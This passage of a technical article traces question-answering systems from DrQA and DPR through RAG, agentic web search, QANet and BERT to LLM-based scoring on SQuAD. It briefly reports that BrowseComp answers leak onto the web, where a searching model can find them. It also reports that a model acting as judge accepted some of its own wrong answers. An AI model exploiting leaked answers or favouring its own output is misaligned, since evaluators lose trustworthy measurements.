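| WebQuestions | 11.8 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| WikiMovies | 24.5 | 34.3 | 36.5 | not reported |

Adapting the reader to each dataset separately gave most of the improvement on the three added sets. The group concluded that extra examples of the same kind of question helped more than training on other kinds. YodaQA has a large lead on WebQuestions partly because people answered that dataset's questions from Freebase, a database that YodaQA consults.

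### From 69.5 to 27.1

On SQuAD's development questions, Document Reader's exact-match score was 69.5 when it was given the right paragraph, 49.4 when it was given the whole article, and 27.1 when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. Multitask training raised the last figure to 29.8, still less than half the score with the right paragraph.

Chen, Fisch and colleagues blamed the fall from 69.5 to 49.4 on sentences that are close to the topic of the question but don't answer it. An article has many more of these than a paragraph does. The way they trained the reader also made it vulnerable, because every training paragraph contained an answer and softmax compared positions only within that paragraph. Finding an answer in a whole article requires comparing raw scores between paragraphs, but the reader was never trained to give a low score to a paragraph without an answer.

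In *Weaver*, Raison, Mazaré and colleagues (2018) tested how much this mattered. They gave DrQA's reader better word vectors and let it process an article in one piece, which raised its score to 59.1 when it was given the right article. Training it on whole articles raised that score to 64.7. The last two rows of the table show results for their own network, Weaver, which runs LSTMs alternately along the question and the passage, and which they also trained on whole articles.

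| Text to search | DrQA | Improved DrQA | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paragraph | 69.5 | not reported | 74.1 |
| Right article | 49.4 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| All of Wikipedia | 27.1 | 39.5 | 42.3 |

Most of the 20 points that DrQA lost between paragraph and article were therefore avoidable. Both improved readers still lost about 25 points between the article and all of Wikipedia, so that loss was not avoidable.

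Part of that drop occurred because the retriever missed the answer completely for 22.2% of the questions. If the original DrQA had lost only those questions and had done as well on the rest as it did with the right article, it would have scored about 38 (0.778 × 49.4), but it scored 27.1. The other 11 points or so must come from competition among five articles and from cases where the answer's text occurred only in an irrelevant place.

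The DrQA group attributed a large part of the drop to questions that make no sense without their paragraph. "In what language were the classes given?" is clear when read with the passage about Tesla, but nobody could answer it from Wikipedia as a whole. Such questions make both the retriever and the reader fail, so this cause overlaps with the others. The group did not count them.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) lists a later system that used Wikipedia's hyperlinks and scored 56.5 on the same task, compared with DrQA's 27.1. More than half of the questions can therefore be answered by a system that isn't given the paragraph, so DrQA's score was well below what is possible on these questions.

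### Learned retrieval

Word matching fails when the question and the text use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" can answer. Their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) replaces word counts with learned vectors. It uses two copies of BERT, a pretrained model, one to turn the question into a vector of 768 numbers and the other to do the same for a passage. The score is the product of the two vectors:

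$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

BiDAF's attention compares every question word with every passage word, which would take far too long for the 21 million 100-word passages in this version of Wikipedia. Because DPR's passage vectors do not depend on the question, a program can compute all of them in advance. Computing them took about nine hours on eight graphics cards, and building an index took another 8.5 hours. Afterwards the system could handle 995 questions per second.

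In training, each question $q$ has one relevant passage $p^+$ and $n$ irrelevant ones $p^-_j$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\, p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\, p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\, p^-_j)}}$$

DPR's accuracy depends a great deal on which irrelevant passages it is trained on. It trains on 128 questions at a time and, for each one, treats the relevant passages of the other 127 as irrelevant, which takes almost no extra computation. These are usually easy to reject, so for every question the researchers added a passage that shares many of the question's words but lacks the answer. On development questions from Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, this raised the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages from 73.0% to 78.0%.

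The table compares DPR with BM25, which is similar to TF-IDF but also adjusts for text length. The last two columns give exact-match scores for the answers that a BERT-based reader extracts.

| Questions | Answer in top 20, BM25 | Answer in top 20, DPR | Final EM, BM25 | Final EM, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
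| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

SQuAD was the only one of five datasets on which word matching found more answers than a trained retriever. Karpukhin and colleagues suggested this was because SQuAD's questions reuse the passage's words and because they cover only about 500 articles, which makes them a skewed sample to learn from. The reuse of words is consistent with how well Document Reader and FastQA did with simple word matching. A retriever that does poorly on SQuAD may do much better on questions from people who haven't seen the answer.

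### Writing the answer instead of copying it

DPR still extracted its answers as spans. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined its retriever with BART, a pretrained model that writes text. Their system, RAG, retrieves the passages $z$ most relevant to a question $q$ and adds up the probability of an answer $a$ over all of them:

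$$P(a \mid q) \approx \sum_{z} P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z)$$

Suppose two passages have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an answer has a probability of 0.5 given the first and 0.9 given the second. The answer's total probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. So several passages can support an answer together, even if none contains its exact words.

RAG, which writes its answers, scored 44.5 EM on Natural Questions, against 41.5 for DPR with its extractive reader. T5, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters and no search, scored 34.5. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes Fusion-in-Decoder, another system that outperformed extractive readers by writing its answers.

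When no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, where an extractive reader would score zero. It may have combined clues from the passages or used what BART had learned in pretraining. This is useful, but RAG's answers are not always quotations that a user can check in the source, as an extractive reader's are even when they are wrong.

### Searching in a loop

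DrQA and basic RAG search once and then answer. Current language models can search, read some of the results, and search again with a better query. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes this agentic search as models using search tools "in loops", usually after breaking a complicated question into parts. In one run reported in *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a team of agents based on GPT-5 averaged 491 steps per question.

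That run used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are deliberately hard to find on the web. By mid-2026 the best models answered about nine in ten correctly. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 in August, and Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the software around the model differs from test to test, as *Jais 3* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) also notes that answers leak onto the public web, where a model can find them while searching.

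A score on the open web also combines finding the right text with reading it, whereas DrQA's three figures separated the two. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, made it possible to separate them again by collecting 100,195 documents for 830 of the questions. People checked that the collection contains the evidence for every answer. Most of the other documents are plausible but unhelpful pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

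| How the model gets its evidence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching with BM25 | 14.6 | 55.9 |
| Searching with learned vectors | 35.4 | 70.1 |
| Receiving all the evidence directly | 93.5 | not reported |

GPT-4.1 could answer almost every question when it had the evidence, but it usually failed to find that evidence itself. GPT-5 did much better with the same search tools, partly because it searched more than 20 times per question, about twice as often as GPT-4.1.

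The advantage of learned vectors is less certain. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that BM25 performs poorly on the long documents in this collection, and that indexing only the beginning of each document almost doubled the accuracy of a smaller model. On the questions in *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat the learned retrievers.

Exact word matching has also returned in a cruder form. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever and let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the raw files with command-line tools such as grep, which lists every line containing a given string. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69.0% to 80.0%. The model supplies synonyms itself, for example by searching for "villain" if "bad guy" finds nothing.

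The new method correctly answered 176 questions that the old one had missed. For 142 of these, the old method had found at least one key document, and for 59 it had found all of them. So even a strong model can have the right text among its search results and fail to use it, much as DrQA did with the right article. Some of the gain may come from being able to open whole documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that giving GPT-4.1 a tool to do this raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

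Searching raw files does not suit every task. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where the aim is to find papers that could inspire new research, agents using grep did much worse than learned retrieval. Searching raw files also scales badly. Li and colleagues enlarged the collection to 400,000 documents, less than a twelfth of the number of Wikipedia articles DrQA searched. Accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell to 37.5%, even though the model used its tools about 122 times per question instead of 39.

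## How did QANet read without a recurrent network?

BiDAF and Document Reader both rely on LSTMs. An LSTM's memory at each word depends on its memory at the word before, so it cannot start on word 400 of a passage until it has finished the first 399. A graphics card can do thousands of calculations at once, but an LSTM leaves much of that capacity unused. BiDAF runs four LSTM layers one after another, which is a large part of why it took about 20 hours to train.

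*QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) removed the recurrent network. In a talk, Yu (2018) said that recurrent networks capture the words near each word, the connections between distant words, and the order of the text. QANet uses convolution for the first, self-attention for the second and a position signal for the third.

### The encoder block

QANet consists mostly of copies of one unit, the encoder block. For each word, a block takes a vector of 128 numbers and returns a new vector of the same length.

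The block first adds a fixed list of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's place in the text. For word $t$, these numbers are $\sin(\omega_i t)$ and $\cos(\omega_i t)$ at many different frequencies $\omega_i$, so each position gets its own pattern. Without them, self-attention would treat the text as an unordered set of words.

**Convolution.** A convolution computes a new vector for each word from the words in a small window around it. QANet's first block uses windows of seven words. An ordinary convolution of this size has 7 × 128 × 128 = 114,688 weights. QANet uses a depthwise separable convolution, which splits the work into two cheaper steps:

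$$y_{t,c} = \sum_{j=-3}^{3} k_{j,c}\, x_{t+j,\,c}, \qquad z_t = W y_t$$

The first step combines the vectors of neighbouring words, handling each entry $c$ separately. The second mixes the entries within each word's vector. Together they use only 896 + 16,384 = 17,280 weights.

**Self-attention.** The attention in earlier sections compared a passage with a question. Self-attention compares every word of a text with every word of the same text:

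$$\alpha_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, W_V x_s$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. Yu's talk uses the sentence "The cat stuck out its tongue and licked its owner". A seven-word window centred on "licked" does not reach "cat", but self-attention can connect the two words in one step. QANet's multi-head self-attention runs eight heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins their results, so one head can link a verb to its subject while another links a pronoun to a name.

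**Feed-forward layer.** A small network then transforms each word's vector separately.

Two additions make it possible to stack many of these layers. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard range, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. For an operation $f$, the result is

$$f(\mathrm{layernorm}(x)) + x$$

Each layer therefore only has to learn a correction to the vector it receives. Yu counted more than 130 layers in QANet, while most neural readers of the time had only a few.

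Apart from the convolutions, the block comes from the Transformer, a translation network that Google researchers published in 2017. BERT uses similar blocks without the convolutions.

### From encoder blocks to an answer

Yu's talk presents BiDAF as the base model, and the overall plan is almost the same.

| Stage | BiDAF | QANet |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Ready-made vector plus a character vector | The same, with longer vectors |
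| Words in context | Bidirectional LSTM | One encoder block with four convolutions |
| Similarity of passage and question words | Learned weights on both vectors and their product | The same |
| Query-to-context attention | One summary for the whole passage | A separate summary for each passage word |
| Modelling | Two-layer bidirectional LSTM | Seven encoder blocks, applied three times |
| Loss and choice of span | Probabilities of the start and end | The same |

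QANet takes its query-to-context attention from the Dynamic Coattention Network. Each question word gets a summary of the passage, and each passage word then gets its own weighted average of those summaries. With the made-up scores for the passage "Tesla moved Prague" and the question "Where Tesla", BiDAF gives all three passage words the same summary, with 67% of the weight on "Tesla". In QANet, the summary for "Tesla" has 87% of its weight on "Tesla", and the summary for "Prague" has 59% on "Prague".

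The merged vectors then go through a stack of seven encoder blocks, each with two convolutions over five-word windows. QANet runs this stack three times with the same parameters, feeding each output back in as the next input. If $M_0$, $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the three outputs, the start and end probabilities are

$$p^1 = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1[M_0; M_1]), \qquad p^2 = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2[M_0; M_2])$$

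QANet then picks the answer span from these probabilities as BiDAF does.

### How much faster was it?

Yu and colleagues replaced QANet's encoder blocks with one, two or three layers of bidirectional LSTM and timed each version on the same graphics card. The table shows how many batches of 32 questions each one processed per second.

| Version | Training | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| QANet | 3.2 | 8.1 |
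| One LSTM layer | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Two LSTM layers | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Three LSTM layers | 0.24 | 0.92 |

QANet trained 3 to 13 times faster than the LSTM versions and answered 4 to 9 times faster. The researchers gave no accuracy figures for the LSTM versions, so the experiment compares only speed. QANet also took 3 hours of training to reach BiDAF's best development-set F1 of 77.0, while BiDAF took 15.

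Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a public contest for training speed, shows a larger gap. QANet took 46 minutes to reach an F1 of 75, while BiDAF took more than seven and a half hours. But QANet ran on one of Google's specialised chips and BiDAF on an older graphics card, so some of the difference is due to hardware.

A later entry suggests that recurrence does not have to be slow. Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *FastFusionNet*, replaced the LSTMs in an existing reader with simple recurrent units. At each word, an LSTM multiplies its previous output by large matrices to compute its gates. In a simple recurrent unit the gates depend only on the current word, so the network can do the matrix multiplications for all words at once. Only a quick update remains sequential:

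$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot \tilde{x}_t$$

Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is new content computed from word $t$. FastFusionNet reached an F1 of 75 in under 19 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Its final score on the development set was 82.5, almost the same as the 82.7 that QANet reached without extra data.

Unlike a recurrent network, self-attention compares every pair of words in a text. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, from 14,400 for a 120-word passage to 25 million for a 5,000-word article. This hardly matters for SQuAD, where Yu and colleagues discarded the few paragraphs with more than 400 words, but it means whole articles take a lot of computation.

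### What do convolution and self-attention contribute?

The ablations on the development set show how much QANet depends on each component.

| Version | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QANet without extra data | 73.6 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary convolutions | 72.9 | 82.0 |
| No self-attention | 72.2 | 81.4 |
| No convolutions | 70.8 | 80.0 |

Removing the convolutions lowered F1 by 2.7 points, twice as much as removing self-attention. Yu and colleagues concluded that the two complement each other, with convolution capturing local structure and self-attention capturing connections across the whole passage.

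The 1.3-point loss probably understates how much distant words matter, because stacked convolutions also carry information over long distances. Each layer extends the reach of the one before. By the end of the third run, QANet's convolutions alone can draw on words up to 96 places away in either direction, a range that covers most of a typical SQuAD passage.

In *Fast Reading Comprehension with ConvNets*, Wu, Lao and colleagues (2017) replaced all of BiDAF's LSTMs with convolutions and used no self-attention. Some of the convolutions skip words to cover a wider stretch of text. F1 stayed at 77.3, and each training step was 19 times faster. The same change lowered Document Reader's score by more than 5 points, so convolutions can't safely replace LSTMs in every design. The convolutional BiDAF learned nothing useful without residual connections.

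### More training data by back-translation

Because QANet trained quickly, Yu and colleagues could train it on more examples. They made these by back-translation, translating a text into another language and back to get a paraphrase. In an example from Yu's talk, translating a sentence about tea and Buddhist monks into French and back changed "primarily" to "mostly" and "previously" to "in the past".

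For each SQuAD passage, the program worked as follows:

1. Split the passage into sentences and translate each one into French in five different ways.
2. Translate each French version back into English in five ways, which gives 25 paraphrases per sentence.
3. Build a new passage by picking one paraphrase at random for each sentence.
4. Find the answer again in the new passage.
5. Keep the question as it was, since a paraphrase might change what it asks.

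The fourth step is needed because the translation may have reworded the answer. The program compares the first and last words of the original answer with every word of the paraphrased sentence by counting the pairs of neighbouring letters they share. The best matches become the start and end of the new answer.

In one example, the original answer was "Department of Pre-Professional Studies", and the paraphrased sentence contained both "All departments" and "Department of Preparatory Studies". Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) reused the method in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*. They compared two words by dividing the number of adjacent letter pairs they shared by the number of distinct pairs across both. Ignoring capitals, "departments" scores 9/10 against "Department" and the exact match scores 1, so the program starts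 the answer at "Department" and ends it at "Studies".

The new answer gives the department the wrong name, but it is still the right span to select in the new passage. If no word is similar enough, the program discards the paraphrase. "Mostly" and "primarily" share only one of their 11 distinct letter pairs, "ly", so the program would probably discard a paraphrase that swapped one for the other at the start or end of an answer. The method therefore favours paraphrases that leave the answer's first and last words largely unchanged.

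Doubling the training data with French paraphrases raised F1 on the development set from 82.7 to 83.2, and adding an equal number of German ones raised it to 83.4. Sampling original, French and German examples in a 3:1:1 ratio gave the best result, 83.8. When French paraphrases outnumbered the originals two to one, the score was 83.1, which Yu and colleagues attributed to translation errors.

These last differences are small. When Wu and colleagues trained BiDAF for their comparison with convolutions, its F1 varied by about 0.4 between runs, so the total gain of 1.1 points is more convincing than the ranking of the mixtures.

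Back-translation helped much less once readers were pretrained. Longpre and colleagues tried 12 ways of adding paraphrases to the training data of XLNet, which scored 94.5 F1 on SQuAD without them. None of the 12 raised that score, or the average on six datasets that XLNet had not trained on. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) found no consistent benefit on text classification either. They suggested that pretraining already exposes a network to the varied wording that paraphrases are meant to supply.

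Small specialist datasets may be an exception. *Data Augmentation for Biomedical Factoid Question Answering* (2022) trained a pretrained model on a few thousand biomedical examples. Adding paraphrases from three languages raised the model's score from 89.6 to 92.7 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

### Architecture, extra data and pretrained vectors

With the extra data, QANet scored 76.2 EM and 84.6 F1 on the SQuAD test set, compared with 73.2 EM and 81.8 F1 for the best documented result at the time. Yu and colleagues did not report a test score without the extra data, so only the development set results separate the effect of the model from that of the data. On that set, QANet scored 5.4 F1 points higher than BiDAF when both were trained on the original questions, and the back-translated data added another 1.1 points.

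Most of the improvement over BiDAF therefore came from the new network and how the researchers trained it. But the 5.4 points also include the effects of longer word vectors and of randomly skipping layers during training, which alone added 0.2 points. Others have had trouble matching the result. When the Korean internet company NAVER rebuilt both readers, QANet scored 79.8 and BiDAF scored 77.8, a gap of only 2 points.

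*Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (Mihaylov and Frank, 2019) reports that QANet scored slightly lower than BiDAF on questions about summaries of books and films, at 48.7 against 49.6 on a measure of word overlap. QANet's advantage in speed is better established than its advantage in accuracy.

By April 2018 QANet was first on the SQuAD leaderboard, with 82.2 EM and 88.6 F1 for a single network and 83.9 EM and 89.7 F1 for an ensemble. Yu said in a talk that the top-ranked system also used ELMo, which takes word vectors from a pretrained language model that has processed the surrounding sentence. Yu put ELMo's contribution at 4.0 F1 points but did not break down the leaderboard result. That figure exactly matches the single network's gain over its earlier 84.6 F1, which back-translation and the encoder block do not explain.

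ELMo was just as useful to the older BiDAF. In NAVER's experiments, it raised BiDAF's F1 from 77.8 to 82.7, the same score that Yu and colleagues had reported for QANet without extra data.

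## Why did pretrained models replace specialised readers, and how do current models score?

BiDAF's word layer gives "bank" the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". Its later layers must distinguish the two meanings, and they learn to do this only from SQuAD's 87,599 training questions. A pretrained model learns such distinctions from ordinary text, which is far more plentiful. Pretraining first gave existing readers better word vectors, and within a year it had made most of their layers unnecessary.

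### ELMo: word vectors that depend on the sentence

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained two LSTM networks on about 30 million sentences, one to predict each word from the words before it and the other to predict it from the words after it. This training needs no human-written questions, because the words to predict are already in the text.

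Each network has two layers, so every word $k$ ends up with three vectors: $h_{k,0}$, which depends only on its spelling, and $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$, which also reflect the sentence around it. ELMo mixes them into one:

$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

The weights $s_j$ sum to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. A reader learns these four numbers from SQuAD along with its own parameters, while the language model stays fixed. The reader then appends the ELMo vector to its usual word vector.

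Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an improved BiDAF with a self-attention layer. The model's F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set rose from 81.1 to 85.8, and an ensemble of 11 copies reached 87.4, the best score on the leaderboard in November 2017. On the development set, F1 was 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with vectors from only ELMo's top layer and 85.2 with vectors from all three layers. Most of the gain therefore came from using contextual vectors, and combining the layers added about half a point.

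### BERT: question and passage in one input

ELMo still needed a reader built for the task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google removed that requirement with *BERT*. They pretrained the whole network, then adapted it to SQuAD by adding only two vectors. BERT is a stack of Transformer blocks, which are like QANet's encoder blocks without the convolutions. The smaller version has 12 blocks and 110 million parameters, and the larger has 24 blocks and 340 million.

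BERT takes the question and the passage as a single text, with a marker at the start and a separator between them. It splits rare words into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Each piece starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage.

Self-attention then runs over the joined text. For the toy passage "Tesla moved Prague" and the question "Where Tesla", the joined text has five words, ignoring the markers, so one attention head computes 25 weights. Four relate question words to question words, nine relate passage words to passage words, and the other twelve link the two texts in both directions. BiDAF used separate layers to relate words within each text and between the texts, and it compared the texts only once. The larger BERT compares them in each of its 24 blocks, with 16 heads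 per block.

| BiDAF layer | What does its work in BERT |
|---|---|
| Character layer | Word pieces |
| Word layer | Learned vectors for the pieces |
| Contextual layer | Self-attention within each text |
| Attention flow layer | Self-attention between the two texts |
| Modelling layer | Later blocks of the same kind |
| Output layer | A start vector and an end vector |

Joining the two texts would not have been enough without self-attention, as Xiong and colleagues' poor result with a single LSTM suggests.

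### Pretraining on hidden words

ELMo uses two networks, one to process the text before a word and the other to process the text after it. A network with several layers that used both sides at once could not learn by predicting words in the usual way, because the neighbouring positions would already contain information about the word being predicted. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding 15% of the word pieces and training BERT to restore them from the text on both sides. This is a cloze test, and they cite the 1953 original as their inspiration.

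BERT replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The mask symbol never occurs in SQuAD, so a network that had learned to make predictions only at that symbol would be poorly prepared for SQuAD's questions.

BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Hiding 15% of the words makes about 500 million gaps to fill in one pass, roughly 400 times the number of CNN and Daily Mail training questions. Many of these gaps are easy, like the missing prepositions in the Children's Book Test, but together they cover far more vocabulary and subject matter than any question set. BERT also learned to predict whether one stretch of text followed another or came from somewhere else.

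Devlin and colleagues measured what each part of the pretraining contributed to the smaller BERT's F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 development set.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 88.5 |
| No prediction of the next stretch of text | 87.9 |
| Also sees only the words to the left | 77.8 |
| The same, with a bidirectional LSTM on top | 84.9 |

Restricting BERT to the words on the left lowered its score by about ten points, partly because the vector for a word then contained nothing about the words after it, which made it hard to tell where an answer starts. Adding a bidirectional LSTM on top supplied that information and recovered seven of the ten points. The remaining three-point gap is better evidence for the pretraining method.

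### Two vectors choose the span

BERT produces a final vector $T_i$ for each word piece in the passage. To answer SQuAD questions, it needs only a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$:

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}, \qquad \text{score}(i, j) = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j \quad (j \ge i)$$

The end probabilities have the same form, with $E$ in place of $S$. BERT returns the span from $i$ to $j$ with the highest score. This rule is equivalent to BiDAF's, because adding the start and end scores ranks spans in the same order as multiplying the start and end probabilities.

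In the larger BERT, $S$ and $E$ have 1,024 numbers each, so only 2,048 of its 340 million parameters start untrained. Fine-tuning on SQuAD then adjusts all the parameters a little. This took about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips to reach a development-set F1 of 91.0. The bulk of the computation had moved to pretraining, which Google had to do only once for all tasks.

The table shows SQuAD 1.1 test scores. The human score comes from the leaderboard and is higher than the one for version 1.0.

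| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, single | not reported | 85.8 |
| QANet, ensemble | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| Human score | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| nlnet, ensemble (best entry without BERT) | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| BERT, single | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| BERT, ensemble of seven | 87.4 | 93.2 |

Both BERT entries were also trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but leaving it out lowered F1 by at most 0.4 points. A single BERT therefore matched the best ensemble of specialised readers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. The larger BERT scored 2.4 F1 points higher than the smaller one on the development set, so size clearly helped.

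Later models changed the pretraining more than the output. *SpanBERT* (2019) describes a version of BERT that hides whole runs of words and learns to predict each run from the vectors at its edges, which is close to the SQuAD task. It outperformed BERT, especially on tasks that involve choosing spans. LUKE, a 2020 model with special vectors for named entities, reached 95.0 F1 on SQuAD's development set. Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted even more of its answers, leaving very little room for improvement.

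Researchers also made the models smaller. OpenCodePapers' *question answering on squad11 dev*, a collection of published scores, lists DistilBERT at 85.8 F1 with 66 million parameters. DistilBERT is a fifth the size of the larger BERT and scores about the same as BiDAF with ELMo.

### Testing a model that writes its answers

ChatGPT and similar models write text and have no start or end vectors. To test one on SQuAD, a researcher gives it the passage and question in a prompt, asks for a short answer from the passage, and runs the usual scoring script on the reply. The model may never have been trained on the expected length of SQuAD answers, so it can easily give a correct answer in the wrong form. In *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System* (2023), ChatGPT scored 44.4 EM and 67 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, well below BiDAF.

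One SQuAD passage explains that solving the travelling salesman problem for Germany's 15 largest cities does not help with a tour of Milan. The question asks for an example of a case that the German solution does not help with. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) considers the reply "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan", which is correct but has an EM of 0. The closest reference answer contains the phrases "round trip through all sites in Milan" and "whose total length is at most 10 km". After the scoring script removes articles, the reply has 13 words and the reference has 15. They share 8, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (13 + 15), or 0.57.

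The prompt can make such mismatches more likely. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on Indian financial regulations that follows SQuAD's format. For questions involving numbers, the models had instructions both to show their calculations and to leave out any preamble. The paper names this conflict as one cause of the gap between format and content scores.

Sekharan and colleagues tested five models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0's public development set, 4,990 of which have an answer in the passage. A program had optimised the wording of the prompt, and the models had to return only the answer, in a fixed format. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on 87,000 SQuAD training examples. The table shows the percentage of the answerable questions on which each model exactly matched a reference answer, calculated from the counts in the paper.

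| Model | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 93.8 |

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, beat both commercial models by more than nine points. It is very unlikely to read better than they do. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model where crowdworkers tend to start and end an answer, which greatly raises its exact-match (EM) score.

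Sekharan and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, judge the mismatches in two ways to see how many were real mistakes. In the first, it saw only the reference answers and the model's answer, and judged how close they were in meaning. In the second, it saw the passage and the question but not the reference answers, and judged whether the passage fully supported the model's answer.

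| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 3,937 | 4,220 |
| Answers that did not match | 888 | 599 |
| Accepted as equivalent to a reference | 315 | 247 |
| Accepted as supported by the passage | 846 | 563 |

When answers that the passage supports are added to the exact matches, each model has 4,783, or 95.9% of the answerable questions, and Gemini's lead of almost six points disappears. Gemini still leads, 89.5% to 85.2%, under the stricter comparison with the references.

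The 95.9% figure depends on the judge's accuracy, which no person checked. The judge also accepted over 90% of the models' answers to questions that SQuAD 2.0 labels unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge was too lenient.

### Can a language model mark the answers?

Ho and colleagues tested such judges in the study where they found that EM and F1 agree poorly with people. They chose four datasets, partly because models had not yet solved them, and used about 1,000 questions from each. Quoref tests whether a reader can tell what pronouns and other expressions refer to. DROP often requires arithmetic, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from several texts. The researchers left out yes-or-no questions because EM marks them well enough.

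Eight open-weight models from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families wrote out their reasoning before answering. Three other models labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Each judging prompt included six marked examples, followed by the question, the passage, the reference answer and the answer to be judged.

For the human comparison, two of the researchers marked all eight models' answers to 200 questions. They discarded 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 161. The table shows how closely each marking method correlated with their judgement, averaged over the eight models.

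| Marked by | Correlation | Correlation without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 | not applicable |
| F1 | 0.40 | not applicable |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.91 |

For the F1 figure, an answer counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. Other cut-offs helped little, and the best reached 0.45. All three judges did better without the passage, perhaps because comparing two short answers is simple and the extra text is a distraction.

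The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On DROP, Gemma 2 27B beat Llama 3.1 70B on EM (45.6 to 34.2) and F1 (56.0 to 50.8), but Llama scored higher with the Qwen judge (83.3 to 75.3). Mixtral 8x7B had an EM of only 0.1 on the same questions, yet the judge marked 60.6% of its answers as correct.

Agreement between the researchers and the judge was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names, but only 0.35 for occupations. One question asked which profession two men shared, and the reference answer was "actor". One model listed actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer, which the researchers marked wrong and the judge marked right.

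Ho and colleagues also looked for favouritism by counting the mismatched answers that a model accepted as its own judge while all six other judges rejected them. The share was 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and below 1% for the three other models they tested.

The study is good evidence that a strong model marks free-form answers better than word matching does, but its exact figures deserve some caution. Only one person marked each answer, and all the models were open-weight. EM's 0.22 is probably also lower than it would be on typical data, because the checked questions must include unusually few exact matches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 checked answers matched a reference exactly, although 61.0% of its answers did on the full Quoref sample.

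The 39 discarded questions are a more practical problem. Nearly a fifth of the sampled questions had a wrong reference answer, and a judge that compares responses with a wrong reference will reject correct ones.

### Has the test leaked into the training data?

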